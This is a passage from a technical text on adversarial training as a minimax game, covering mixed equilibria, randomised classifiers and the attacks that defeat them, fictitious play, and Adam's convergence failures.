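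Stationarity, the target in these results, is a weak condition. In the matching game, every pair with w = δ is stationary because both gradients vanish there. The training loss is 0 at all of these pairs, but the worst-case loss ranges from 1 to 4. Nouiehed and colleagues give a game, −θ² + δ² + 4θδ, whose only stationary pair is (0, 0). At that pair, each player's choice is the worst possible response to the other's. An algorithm that overcame the hardness results could therefore still return a model with no robustness.

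Concavity in δ alone changes this. The adversary's problem is then solvable, and the trainer can work on the worst-case loss φ directly. But φ may have kinks, where an ordinary gradient is a poor measure of progress. For φ(θ) = |θ|, the slope is 1 at θ = 0.001, although the point is almost optimal. Theorists therefore use a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope,

min over z of φ(z) + L‖z − θ‖²,

with L again the largest rate at which the gradient of the game's loss changes. For |θ| with L = 1, the envelope's slope at 0.001 is only 0.002. A small slope means that a nearly stationary point of φ lies close to θ.

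Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) showed in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that a broad class of gradient methods needs on the order of 1/ε³ gradient computations to bring the slope below ε, and 1/ε⁶ if the gradients are noisy. Making the tolerance ten times smaller therefore requires a thousand times as many gradient computations without noise, and a million times as many with it. Known algorithms match both rates, up to a logarithmic factor in the noiseless case.

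The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out peaks below the maximum, can replace concavity in the adversary's problem. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, proves tight bounds for gradient descent-ascent under this condition, again for reaching a stationary point of φ. The theorem assumes an unconstrained adversary, so it does not apply to perturbations confined to a cube, though the similar peak heights that Mądry and colleagues found might suggest such a condition.

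None of these one-sided guarantees covers the averaged iterate. Nouiehed and colleagues prove that at least one iterate of the run is nearly stationary, and Sinha and colleagues' bound on the average squared gradient applies to an iterate picked at random. The average of several stationary points need not be stationary. In the earlier two-weight network, for instance, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are perfect solutions, but the gradient is not zero at their average.

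## Letting the players randomise

A loss that is neither convex in θ nor concave in δ becomes both if each player may choose a probability distribution instead of a single move. Let the trainer draw θ from a distribution P and the adversary draw δ from a distribution Q, independently of each other, and write L(P, Q) for the expected loss. Suppose the trainer tosses a coin that lands heads with probability t, then draws θ from P on heads and from P′ on tails. The expected loss is

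t L(P, Q) + (1 − t) L(P′, Q),

which is linear in the trainer's distribution. The same argument shows that it is linear in the adversary's distribution, even if L is the loss of a deep network. A linear function is both convex and concave, so the game over distributions is convex-concave. Game theorists call a distribution over moves a mixed strategy and a single move a pure one.

The trainer ends up with a collection of models and a rule for drawing one at random, which is less convenient than a single model. The adversary has to choose its perturbation before the draw. An adversary that sees the draw first can attack each model separately, which raises the expected loss to the average of the models' worst-case losses φ(θ).

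### Glicksberg's theorem

Von Neumann's theorem covers games with finitely many moves, but parameters and perturbations vary continuously. Glicksberg extended the theorem to games with continuous choices in 1952. If each player chooses from a nonempty compact set and the loss is continuous, the game has an exact mixed equilibrium, which is a saddle point of L(P, Q).

Glicksberg's proof used a fixed-point theorem. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) describes another proof that needs only the finite case. This proof approximates the game by finite games, takes an equilibrium of each, and uses continuity to show that these equilibria converge to an equilibrium of the original game. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) extends the theorem to games with infinitely many players.

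In adversarial training, the adversary's cube is compact and the cross-entropy of a network with continuous activation functions is continuous, so the theorem applies once we bound the parameters. It does not cover the error rate, which jumps from 0 to 1 when an input crosses a decision boundary.

### What the average is an average of

Represent each model in a run by the distribution that puts all its weight on that model. The average of these T distributions is the uniform distribution over the T models, so averaging no longer involves adding up coordinates. Call this distribution P̄, and let Q̄ be the uniform distribution over the run's perturbations. Their duality gap is

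gap(P̄, Q̄) = max over δ of (1/T) Σ L(θₜ, δ) − min over θ of (1/T) Σ L(θ, δₜ).

This is exactly (R_θ + R_δ)/T, by the first identity in the proof of the averaging theorem. We no longer need the step that used Jensen's inequality, so low regret alone gives an approximate mixed equilibrium.

The remaining difficulty is achieving low regret, because gradient steps can get stuck when the loss is not convex in θ and concave in δ.

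### Multiplicative weights over known corruptions

In *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) avoid the trainer's half of this difficulty by assuming that ordinary training works well enough. They consider m known corruptions of the data, such as a tinted background, and write Lᵢ(θ) for the loss under corruption i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their training oracle takes any weights pᵢ on the corruptions and returns parameters θ whose weighted loss Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(θ) is at most α times the lowest possible, where α = 1 means perfect training.

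Each round has two steps. The adversary gives corruption i a weight proportional to

exp( η × the total loss of all earlier models under corruption i ),

and the trainer then trains a new network on data mixed in these proportions. After T rounds, the output is the uniform distribution over the T networks. Let V be the lowest worst-case loss of any single model. With η = √(ln m / 2T), the output satisfies

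max over i of (1/T) Σ Lᵢ(θₜ) ≤ αV + √(2 ln m / T).

This is because some model has a loss of at most V under every corruption, and hence under every mixture of them, so the trained network's loss is at most αV in each round. The adversary's weights follow a no-regret rule, so no single corruption would have raised the average loss by more than √(2 ln m / T). The same bound holds if V is replaced by the lowest worst-case expected loss of any distribution over models, which can be smaller than V.

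For four corruptions and 50 networks, the second term is 0.24, which is large for a loss between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 28,000 networks. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound of α(1 + η)V + (ln m)/(ηT) for a fixed η, which is better when V is small. With α = 1, V = 0.05, 5,000 networks and η = 0.1, this bound is 0.058 and the first is 0.074.

They tested the method on MNIST with networks that had one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Each of four experiments used the original images and three corrupted versions. The first experiment changed the background, the second shrank the digit by 25% along one or both axes, the third added random pixel noise, and the fourth used one version of each kind. The table shows the cross-entropy on the worst of the four versions, with 50 networks, averaged over ten runs. Every row except the last gives the expected loss of a network drawn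 at random.

| Training method | Background | Shrinking | Pixel noise | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All networks on one version (best choice) | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Each network on one version, in turn | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
| Equal mixture of versions | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Multiplicative weights | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Multiplicative weights, averaged predictions | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

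Multiplicative weights helped most where the equal mixture did badly, and made little difference for pixel noise. The weights settled at similar values in every run. The experiment does not test the bound itself, because cross-entropy can exceed 1. The adversary also chose only among fixed corruptions, so the results do not show how the networks would fare against perturbations computed to fool them.

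### From many models to one

Chen and colleagues prove that reducing the output to a single solution is NP-hard in general, even with a perfect oracle. In their construction, a solution is a set of k items, and each of m loss functions adds up the values it assigns to the chosen items. For each loss function, there is a set with a loss of 1 under that function and 0 under all the others. Drawing one of these m sets uniformly at random gives an expected loss of 1/m under every function, while any fixed set has a higher worst-case loss. The lowest worst-case loss of a fixed set is less than 3/m if a certain packing problem has a solution and at least 4/m if it doesn't. Finding a set within 1/m of the best would therefore determine whether the packing problem has a solution, which is NP-hard. The difficulty arises even though the loss functions are linear, because the average of two different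 sets of k items is not itself a set of k items.

A single model is easy to find when the losses have more structure. If every Lᵢ is convex in the parameters, the averaged parameters θ̄ satisfy the same bound as the collection. This follows from Jensen's inequality, as before, but it doesn't apply to neural networks because their losses aren't convex in the parameters. The other option is to average the predictions, so that the model outputs (1/T) Σ f(θₜ, x). This only requires the loss to be convex in the prediction, which is true of cross-entropy and squared loss however the network computes its output. The resulting network is larger because it contains all T networks and a final layer that averages their outputs.

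Averaging predictions can give a much lower cross-entropy than drawing a model at random. If one model gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their cross-entropies are 0.105 and 2.303, so drawing either with equal probability gives an expected cross-entropy of 1.204. Averaging their predictions gives the right class a probability of 0.5, for a cross-entropy of 0.693. The same effect produces the large drop in the last row of the table, and it would help other collections of networks too.

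The error rate is not convex in the prediction, so this guarantee does not extend to accuracy. For example, a two-class problem might have three inputs and three models, where each model gives the right answer a probability of 0 on a different input and 0.51 on the other two. A model drawn at random is wrong a third of the time. The averaged prediction gives the right answer a probability of 0.34 on every input, so it is always wrong.

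A majority vote is safer. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the models are wrong, so the vote's worst-case error rate is at most twice that of a random draw. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) makes randomised classifiers deterministic by fixing several random draws in advance and taking their majority vote.

### A continuum of attacks, and the cost of storage

The bound contains ln m, which is infinite if the adversary can choose any point in a cube. Chen and colleagues extend their algorithm to convex sets of attacks by replacing multiplicative weights with gradient ascent. If the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the term √(2 ln m / T) becomes r√(2/T), where r is the length of the longest attack. For the digits, r is 8.4, so the term is 0.12 after 10,000 networks. But this version assumes that the loss is concave in the attack, an assumption that randomising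 was meant to remove.

A fine grid of attacks removes the need for concavity. If the adversary chooses among 100 values for each of 784 pixels, every allowed perturbation is within 0.084 of a grid point. The logarithm of the number of attacks is only about 3,610, so 722,000 rounds would reduce the regret term to 0.1. However, the adversary would have to maintain a separate weight for each of 10¹⁵⁶⁸ attacks on every image.

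We can also let the trainer learn and the adversary reply, as in ordinary adversarial training. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* does this for a fixed list of K models, where the trainer adjusts only the probability of drawing each one. If losses are at most M and each attack reproduces every model's loss under a best attack to within s, the best probabilities found in T steps are within

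2s + 2M√(K/T)

of optimal. The number of possible attacks does not appear in this bound. With four models, M = 1 and 10,000 steps, the second term is 0.04. The worst-case expected loss is convex in the probabilities, so averaging them over the run is valid, but the mixture can be no better than the list of models allows. The procedure also assumes strong attacks.

One of the MNIST networks has about 814,000 parameters, so storing 50 of them means storing about 41 million. Drawing a model at random requires keeping all T models in memory but running only one per input, while averaging predictions requires running all T. Averaged parameters would need the memory and computation of just one model, which makes them attractive when the loss is convex in θ.

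### When deterministic play has no equilibrium

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that a game of classification under attack has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The trainer may choose any two-class classifier given by the sign of a continuous function. The adversary can move every input by up to a fixed distance, but its payoff is reduced by λ times either the fraction of inputs it moves or the average distance it moves them, where λ is between 0 and 1.

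If the adversary's penalty depends on the fraction of inputs it moves, its best attack moves every correctly classified input it can across the decision boundary and leaves the others where they are. The strip just inside the boundary then contains only inputs of the class opposite to the one the classifier predicts there. The trainer can gain by reversing the prediction in that strip, and the old attack is then no longer the best reply.

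This result depends on the adversary's penalty. Without it, Pinot and colleagues show a pure equilibrium in an example where the two classes are normally distributed on a line. The adversary shifts every input towards the boundary, whether or not it can cross, and the best boundary stays where it was. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) cites the theorem as evidence that the ordinary deterministic game does not always have an equilibrium. That is true in general, as (w − δ)² shows, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which assumes a penalty. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves that an equilibrium exists when the adversary faces no penalty and the trainer may assign any region of the input space to either class.

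Pinot and colleagues also prove that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier h₁. The mixture combines h₁ with h₂, the trainer's best response to the optimal attack on h₁, and gives h₁ a probability greater than both λ and 1 − λ. An attack that fools only h₂ then raises the expected error by less than λ, the penalty for attacking, so the adversary does not make it. An adversary that faced no penalty would still make it.

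### Mixed equilibria for the error rate

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* removes the penalty and lets both players randomise. The loss must be non-negative, bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning it takes the higher value at a jump. The error rate meets these conditions if ties count as errors. An optimal attack distribution then always exists. An optimal distribution over models also exists if the parameters form a compact set and the loss takes the lower value at any jump in the parameters. The error rate lacks this last property, so the theorem in general gives it only approximate equilibria. An exact equilibrium exists if the list of models is finite.

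A three-point example illustrates the gain from randomising. Half of the data are inputs at 0 with label −1. The other half are split equally between −1 and +1 and have label +1. The adversary may move each input by up to 1. Classifier f₁ predicts +1 to the left of −1/2 and −1 elsewhere, and classifier f₂ predicts +1 to the right of 1/2 and −1 elsewhere. If the trainer uses either classifier alone, the adversary can make every prediction wrong. If the trainer chooses between them with a fair coin, the adversary can make only one of the two misclassify an input at 0, and the error rate falls to 3/4.

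The adversary has to randomise as well. If it always moved the inputs at 0 to +1, the trainer could switch to f₁ and reduce the error rate to 1/2. But randomising gives the adversary no advantage against a fixed mixture.

### Are randomised classifiers more robust?

In the three-point example, a classifier that always answers −1 has an error rate of 1/2, so it is more robust than the mixture of f₁ and f₂. More generally, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that in every two-class problem, for any randomised classifier, some deterministic one is at least as robust.

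Let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers +1 on input x. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that answers +1 when h(x) exceeds t. For an example with label +1, the adversary's best attack minimises h. If it lowers h to 0.3, the randomised classifier errs with probability 0.7, and the adversary can fool the deterministic classifiers with t between 0.3 and 1, which are 70% of them. The same holds for label −1, with the adversary raising h. The randomised classifier's worst-case error rate therefore equals the average of the deterministic classifiers' worst-case error rates over all thresholds, so at least one deterministic classifier does no worse than the randomised one. In the three-point example, thresholds below 1/2 give an error rate of 1 and the others give 1/2, so the mean is 3/4.

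The better deterministic classifier may lie outside the set of models the trainer can use, so mixing can still help in practice. With three or more classes, it can help even if every classifier is available. Put one input from each of three classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side length 2, and let the adversary move inputs by up to 1. It can move any two inputs to the midpoint between them, but it cannot bring all three together. A deterministic classifier can protect only one corner, because protecting a corner means giving its label at both neighbouring midpoints. Its worst-case error rate is therefore at least 2/3. A classifier that tosses a fair coin between the two possible labels at each midpoint has a worst-case error rate of 1/2. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, analyse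 such discrete problems with graph theory and conclude that randomisation can matter a great deal when there are more than two classes.

The first experiments with neural networks looked good. Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially and a second on adversarial images generated against the first. Their mixture used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second otherwise. On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 55% accuracy under a projected gradient attack, compared with 42% for the first network alone.

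Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the attack was too weak. It used gradient ascent on the expected loss, so it followed a weighted average of the networks' gradients. If fooling one network requires moving left and fooling the other requires moving right, the average can lead to a perturbation that fools neither. For an input at 0 in the three-point example, the gradients of the logistic loss for f₁ and f₂ cancel exactly. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack goes through the networks one at a time and keeps a change if it doesn't raise the mixture's accuracy. Against mixtures of two small residual networks trained by Pinot and colleagues' method, it lowered the measured accuracy from 61.10% to 40.71%, below the 45.66% of a single adversarially trained network.

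A theorem in Dbouk and Shanbhag's *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later showed that the 61.10% accuracy was impossible. If models have worst-case error rates η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, no mixture of them can have a worst-case error rate below the smallest of the ratios η_k/k. The second network in Pinot and colleagues' method has no robustness, so η₂ = 1, and the first had an error rate of at least 54%. The smaller of 0.54 and 1/2 is 1/2, so no mixture of the two could have a worst-case accuracy above 50%.

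Dbouk and Shanbhag also show exactly when mixing two models helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the models' worst-case error rates, and let r be the fraction of examples on which the adversary can fool either model but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. A mixture beats both models exactly when r > |η₁ − η₂|. The best mixture then picks each model with probability 1/2 and has a worst-case error rate of (η₁ + η₂ − r)/2. The models should therefore be about equally robust and fail on different perturbations. The second requirement is hard to meet because a perturbation that fools one network often fools others.

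The gains from randomising are small under stronger attacks. In the 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10, a single ResNet-18, a standard image network, kept 48.72% accuracy. A random draw from four independently trained networks kept 51.43%, and one from four networks trained to complement one another kept 52.13%. If four networks as robust as the single one had failed on entirely different perturbations, the theoretical limit would have been about 87%. A deterministic ensemble of four networks kept 52.15%, about the same as the random draw, but needed four times as much computation per image.

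*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* reports a similar gain of just over one percentage point for mixtures of ResNet-18 networks. Training a mixture of two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and a mixture of four took about twelve times as long. The evaluation used gradient attacks adapted to mixtures, and these attacks may share the weakness that Dbouk and Shanbhag later found.

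Repeated attempts also weaken a randomised defence. If each query draws a new model, a perturbation that fools half of the models has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

### The mean attack on a linear model

Two-class linear models can have a pure saddle point without concavity in δ, as the earlier argument from Danskin's theorem showed. A mixed equilibrium leads to the same result by another route, which also identifies the attack. Take the logistic loss with a penalty on large weights:

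L(w, δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·(xᵢ + δᵢ))) + (μ/2)‖w‖², with μ > 0.

Although this loss is convex in δ, averaging turns out to be valid for the attacks used at a mixed equilibrium.

The weights are unbounded, but w = 0 has a loss of log 2 against every attack, and the penalty alone exceeds this when ‖w‖² > 2 log 2 / μ. We can therefore restrict w to a ball without affecting the game, and a mixed equilibrium exists by Glicksberg's theorem. Let Q be the adversary's equilibrium distribution. The expected loss against Q is strictly convex in w, so it has a single minimiser w*, and the trainer has no reason to randomise.

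Every attack that the adversary uses at equilibrium must do as much damage to w* as possible. The logistic loss falls strictly as the margin rises, so each of these attacks brings example i to the same margin, the lowest one the adversary can reach:

mᵢ = yᵢ w*·xᵢ − ε‖w*‖₁.

Let δ̄ be the mean of δ under Q. The margin is linear in δ, so δ̄ also brings example i to the margin mᵢ and is therefore a best reply to w*.

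It remains to show that w* is a best reply to δ̄. Since w* minimises the expected loss against Q, the gradient there is zero:

μw* = (1/n) Σᵢ E [ yᵢ(xᵢ + δᵢ) / (1 + exp(mᵢ)) ].

The denominator is the same for every attack in use, so it can come out of the expectation. This leaves

μw* = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ + δ̄ᵢ) / (1 + exp(mᵢ)),

which says that the gradient of the loss against δ̄ is also zero at w*. The loss is convex in w, so w* is a best reply to δ̄, and (w*, δ̄) is a pure saddle point.

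The mean of the attack matters only for pixels with zero weight, since the best attack on the others is unique. Suppose there is one training example with a single pixel x = 0.2, label +1 and ε = 0.3. A positive weight does worse than zero weight because the adversary can push the pixel below zero, and a negative weight also does worse, so w* = 0. One equilibrium attack lowers the pixel by 0.3 with probability 5/6 and raises it by 0.3 with probability 1/6. The mean change is −0.2, so the attacked pixel averages 0, and w = 0 is again the best choice against this attack.

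Equal losses imply equal margins only if the loss always falls as the margin rises. The squared loss does not, which is why the mean attack in (w − δ)² is harmless.

Similarly, if the weights stay bounded during a training run on this linear model and both players' regret per step goes to zero, the distribution of the run's attacks approaches the set of equilibrium distributions, so the averaged attack approaches the set of equilibrium attacks. Low regret is necessary because players who alternate exact best responses can cycle forever, even in a linear game. In the one-pixel example, the trainer chooses a positive weight when the adversary raises the pixel, the adversary then lowers it, the trainer switches to a negative weight, and the adversary raises the pixel again.

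## What the optimiser must do

The averaging theorem requires both players to have low regret, in addition to a convex-concave loss. A trainer who keeps refitting the model to the latest attack can have very high regret.

### Refitting to the latest attack

Take a model with a single weight w and one training example, with input 1 and label +1. The adversary may shift the input by up to 2 in either direction. The loss is

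f(w, δ) = −w(1 + δ) + w²/2,

which is minus the margin plus a penalty on large weights. It is convex in w and linear in δ, so the game is convex-concave.

The saddle point is w = 0, δ = −1. A model with w = 0 ignores its input, so no perturbation can raise its loss. A shift of −1 turns the input into 0, and the penalty then makes w = 0 the trainer's best reply. The worst-case loss for a weight w is φ(w) = −w + 2|w| + w²/2, and the lowest loss any weight can achieve against a shift δ is ψ(δ) = −(1 + δ)²/2.

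Suppose the players take turns making best responses. The trainer fits the clean example and gets w = 1. The adversary replies with δ = −2, and the trainer refits to w = −1. The adversary switches to δ = 2, and the trainer refits to w = 3. The adversary then goes back to δ = −2, so the weight jumps between −1 and 3 forever.

Over a full cycle, the weight averages 1 and the attack averages 0. Training only on the clean example also gives a weight of 1, so the averaged model is no more robust than one trained that way. Since φ(1) = 1.5 and ψ(0) = −0.5, the duality gap is 2, however long training runs.

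The problem comes from the trainer's updates, since the adversary always finds the worst perturbation of the current model. The loss is 7.5 when it attacks w = 3 and 3.5 when it attacks w = −1, for a mean of 5.5. A fixed weight of 1 would have had a mean loss of −0.5 against the same attacks, so the trainer's regret is 6 per round.

### Remembering earlier attacks

One repair is to move only part of the way towards the new best response. A gradient step of size η changes the weight to

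(1 − η)w + η(1 + δ),

so a full refit is a gradient step of size 1. The table shows the long-run averages when the adversary attacks the current model before each step.

| Step size | Averaged weight | Averaged attack | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full refit) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.91 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.01 |

With small steps, the weight stays near zero. It falls by about η per step when positive and rises by about 3η when negative, so it is positive about three quarters of the time. The adversary therefore plays −2 about three times as often as +2, and its attacks average about −1, which is its attack at the saddle point.

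The other repair is to refit fully, but to all the attacks found so far. The trainer starts at w = 1 and the adversary finds −2, so the trainer moves to −1. The adversary then finds +2, which brings the average attack to 0, and the trainer returns to 1. Two more attacks of −2 bring w to 1/3 and then to 0, at which point the attacks average −1. The next attack may push w away from zero again, but each new attack changes the average less, so these movements shrink.

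Both repairs make the weight depend on past attacks as well as the newest one. Refitting to t attacks instead of t − 1 is the same as taking a gradient step of size 1/t against the newest attack. With a fixed step size η, the attack from k steps ago contributes η(1 − η)ᵏ to the weight. The weight therefore reflects roughly the last hundred attacks when η is 0.01, and only the latest when η is 1.

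The loss equals (w − (1 + δ))²/2 plus a term that doesn't involve w. The full-history trainer is therefore playing Orabona's guessing game, with 1 + δ as the number to guess and the mean of the past numbers as its guess. Rescaled to numbers between −1 and 3, Orabona's bound gives a regret of at most 0.033 per round after 10,000 rounds.

Refitting a neural network to the whole history would mean storing every attacked image and retraining on a growing set, neither of which is necessary with small gradient steps.

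### Robust and non-robust features

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that alternating best responses can also fail to converge in larger linear models. Each example has a label y = ±1 and many features, which are independent once the label is known. Feature i has mean yμᵢ, and the adversary may change each feature by up to ε. The trainer minimises the expected value of

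max(0, 1 − y w·(x + δ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

which is the hinge loss of a support vector machine plus a penalty on large weights. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.

This game is not convex-concave because the hinge loss, like the logistic loss, is convex rather than concave in δ. The convexity comes from the flat part of the hinge, where the loss is zero for margins above 1. Cycling does not require this lack of concavity. The one-weight game above keeps only the sloping part of the hinge, so it is convex-concave, and it still cycles.

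The proof concerns a single non-robust feature. Suppose μᵢ and its weight are both positive. The worst attack shifts the feature by −yε, so its mean for the class y = +1 becomes μᵢ − ε, which is zero or negative. By Jensen's inequality, a positive weight on the shifted feature cannot give a lower hinge loss than a zero weight, and it adds to the penalty, so the refitted weight is zero or negative. If it is negative, the adversary shifts the feature in the opposite direction and the next weight is zero or positive.

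Since these weights never keep their sign from one model to the next, the squared distance between consecutive models is at least the sum of the squared weights on non-robust features. The models can converge only if that sum goes to zero, and Balcan and colleagues construct data for which it cannot. In their data, one feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise, and many other features are non-robust and only weakly related to the label. If there are enough weak features and the penalty is strong enough, these features always account for at least a fixed share of the model's total squared weight, and the model's weights do not shrink to zero.

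The game still has an equilibrium, in which the adversary shifts every robust feature by the full ε but each non-robust feature only by μᵢ, so that its mean becomes zero. The trainer then has no use for the non-robust features and gives them zero weight, so the adversary gains nothing by shifting them differently. Balcan and colleagues prove that the trainer's weights are the same in every equilibrium, with zero weight on every non-robust feature. Alternating best responses miss this equilibrium because the adversary always shifts non-robust features by the full ε, which makes them predictive again with the opposite sign.

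The paper compares this procedure with a closed-form method. That method uses the formula for the worst attack on a linear classifier to minimise the worst-case loss φ directly. The minimiser of φ also ignores non-robust features.

In a synthetic experiment, one feature agreed with the label y 70% of the time. About 2,000 others had mean 0.01y and standard deviation 0.01, and the adversary could shift each feature by 0.02. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack, while the closed-form method reached 70% on both. The sum of 2,000 weak features has mean 20y and a standard deviation of only 0.45, so it reveals the label almost perfectly, but the attack moves the mean to −20y. The settings do not meet the non-convergence theorem's sufficient condition, so the problem seems more common than the proof guarantees.

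Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, with ε = 64/255 and five gradient steps per attack. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% for the closed-form method and 20% for alternating training. The weights in alternating training kept moving almost three times as far per round as those in the closed-form method. At ε = 96/255, accuracy under attack was about 50% for the closed-form method and 0% for alternating training.

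With one gradient step per attack, the two methods were about equally robust. Compared with one step, the accuracy of alternating training fell by 10 percentage points with two steps and by almost 20 with three, while the closed-form method improved slightly. Danskin's theorem predicts the one-step result, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising. The gradient against the worst attack on the current weights is the gradient of φ, so the first step is the same in both methods. Later steps in alternating training use an attack computed for weights that have since changed.

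Mądry and colleagues' training loop updates the model once per attack, so it resembles the closed-form method more than alternating best responses. The non-convergence theorem is therefore a reason not to train for long on stale attacks, but it doesn't prove that the usual loop fails.

### Fictitious play

A trainer who refits to all past attacks does half of fictitious play, a method George Brown proposed around 1950 for solving zero-sum games. In every round, each player chooses the best response to the opponent's whole history, treated as a mixed strategy. To complete the method, the adversary would look for the perturbation that does the most damage on average to all earlier models, not just to the current one.

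The moves need not converge. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, shows that when both players in rock-paper-scissors break ties in the same fixed order, they play the first move once, the second three times, the third five times, the first seven times, and so on. After 900 rounds they have played the three moves 280, 300 and 320 times. If a win is worth 1, the duality gap of these frequencies is 0.044, and it falls to 0.0044 after 90,000 rounds.

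Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the gap goes to zero in every finite zero-sum game. Her proof keeps a running score for each move, namely the total payoff it would have earned against the opponent's history. The difference between the row player's best score and the column player's best score, divided by the number of rounds, is the duality gap. The proof is by induction on the size of the game:

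- Cut the run into blocks of t* rounds. If every move of both players is a best response at some point in a block, all of a player's scores must have been close together during it. The difference at the end of the block is then at most 4at*, where a is the largest payoff in absolute value.
- If some move is never a best response during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it. The induction hypothesis covers that game, so for a large enough t* the difference grows by less than ½εt* in the block, where ε is the desired gap.
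- Start from the last block in which every move was a best response and add up the growth since then. After t rounds the difference is at most 4at* + ½εt, and this is below εt once t exceeds 8at*/ε. If there was no such block, the same bound holds from the start.

The proof gives a very slow rate because each extra move multiplies the number of rounds needed to reach a gap of ε by roughly 1/ε. If one player has m moves and the other has n, the bound on the gap after t rounds is of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten moves per player, halving this bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds.

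Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) in every game, which would match standard no-regret algorithms. In 2014, Daskalakis and Pan found games with n moves per player where the gap shrinks only at a rate of t^(−1/n) (*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*). Their example depends on breaking ties between moves in the least helpful way, which left open whether the conjecture holds under a fixed tie-breaking rule.

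Wang refuted this weaker version with a game that has ten moves per player, no ties after the first round, and a convergence rate no better than t^(−1/3). Nine of the moves form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. The players stay in one copy for about t^(2/3) rounds before moving to the next. Each visit is like a fresh start because the links between copies cancel earlier progress.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extend the construction to arbitrarily slow polynomial rates. For every k ≥ 2 they give a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player and a gap of order t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. They build the game for k + 1 by adding 2k + 3 moves per player to the game for k. One of these moves ends a long stretch of play in the old game, and the others reset its scores so that a similar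 stretch can begin. With 76 moves per player the rate is t^(−1/8), so a gap ten times smaller takes 100 million times as many rounds. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

Fictitious play is therefore valid for estimating a mixed equilibrium but can be extremely slow. It is also not a no-regret algorithm. Suppose a player has two moves and loses 1 whenever the opponent picks the same one. An opponent who knows the history can predict every best response and match it, so the player loses 1 every round, although playing the better of the two moves every time would have lost at most half the rounds. Robinson's theorem applies only when the opponent uses fictitious play too.

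The remedy is to react less sharply. Abernethy and colleagues note that follow-the-regularised-leader, a standard family of no-regret algorithms, is a smoothed version of fictitious play. It chooses the action that minimises total past loss plus a penalty, so a single round cannot change the choice much. In the one-weight game, the trainer's w²/2 term is such a penalty, so refitting to the full history has low regret. Another option is to choose how far to move in each round. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) gives a method that moves both players towards their best responses by whatever fraction, above a small minimum, most reduces the duality gap. The gap shrinks like 1/T, with a constant that depends on the game.

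*Fictitious play for continuous games revisited* (Danskin, 1981) showed that fictitious play also converges in continuous games on compact sets, even if the players' best responses are only approximate. For a neural network, the equilibrium estimate would again be the whole list of models, not their averaged weights.

Even when the gap goes to zero, the averages may keep moving. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) describes a game in which one player has two moves and may play the first with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 at equilibrium. That player's average approaches this range but never settles on one value, however the players break ties. The estimate can still be valid, so waiting for the averaged strategy to stop changing is a poor test of convergence.

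### Adam and rare large gradients

The regret bounds for gradient descent do not automatically cover Adam, the optimiser behind most large neural networks. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradients g and one of their squares:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ and vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ².

The optimiser then moves the parameter by −αₜ mₜ/√vₜ, where αₜ is the step size. Dividing by √vₜ gives parameters with small gradients a larger learning rate.

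*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives a simple convex problem on which Adam's average regret does not go to zero. The parameter lies between −1 and 1, and the loss has slope C > 2 in every third step and slope −1 in the other two. Over each three steps, the slopes add up to C − 2, which is positive, so the best fixed choice is −1. Adam can still end up at +1, the worst choice.

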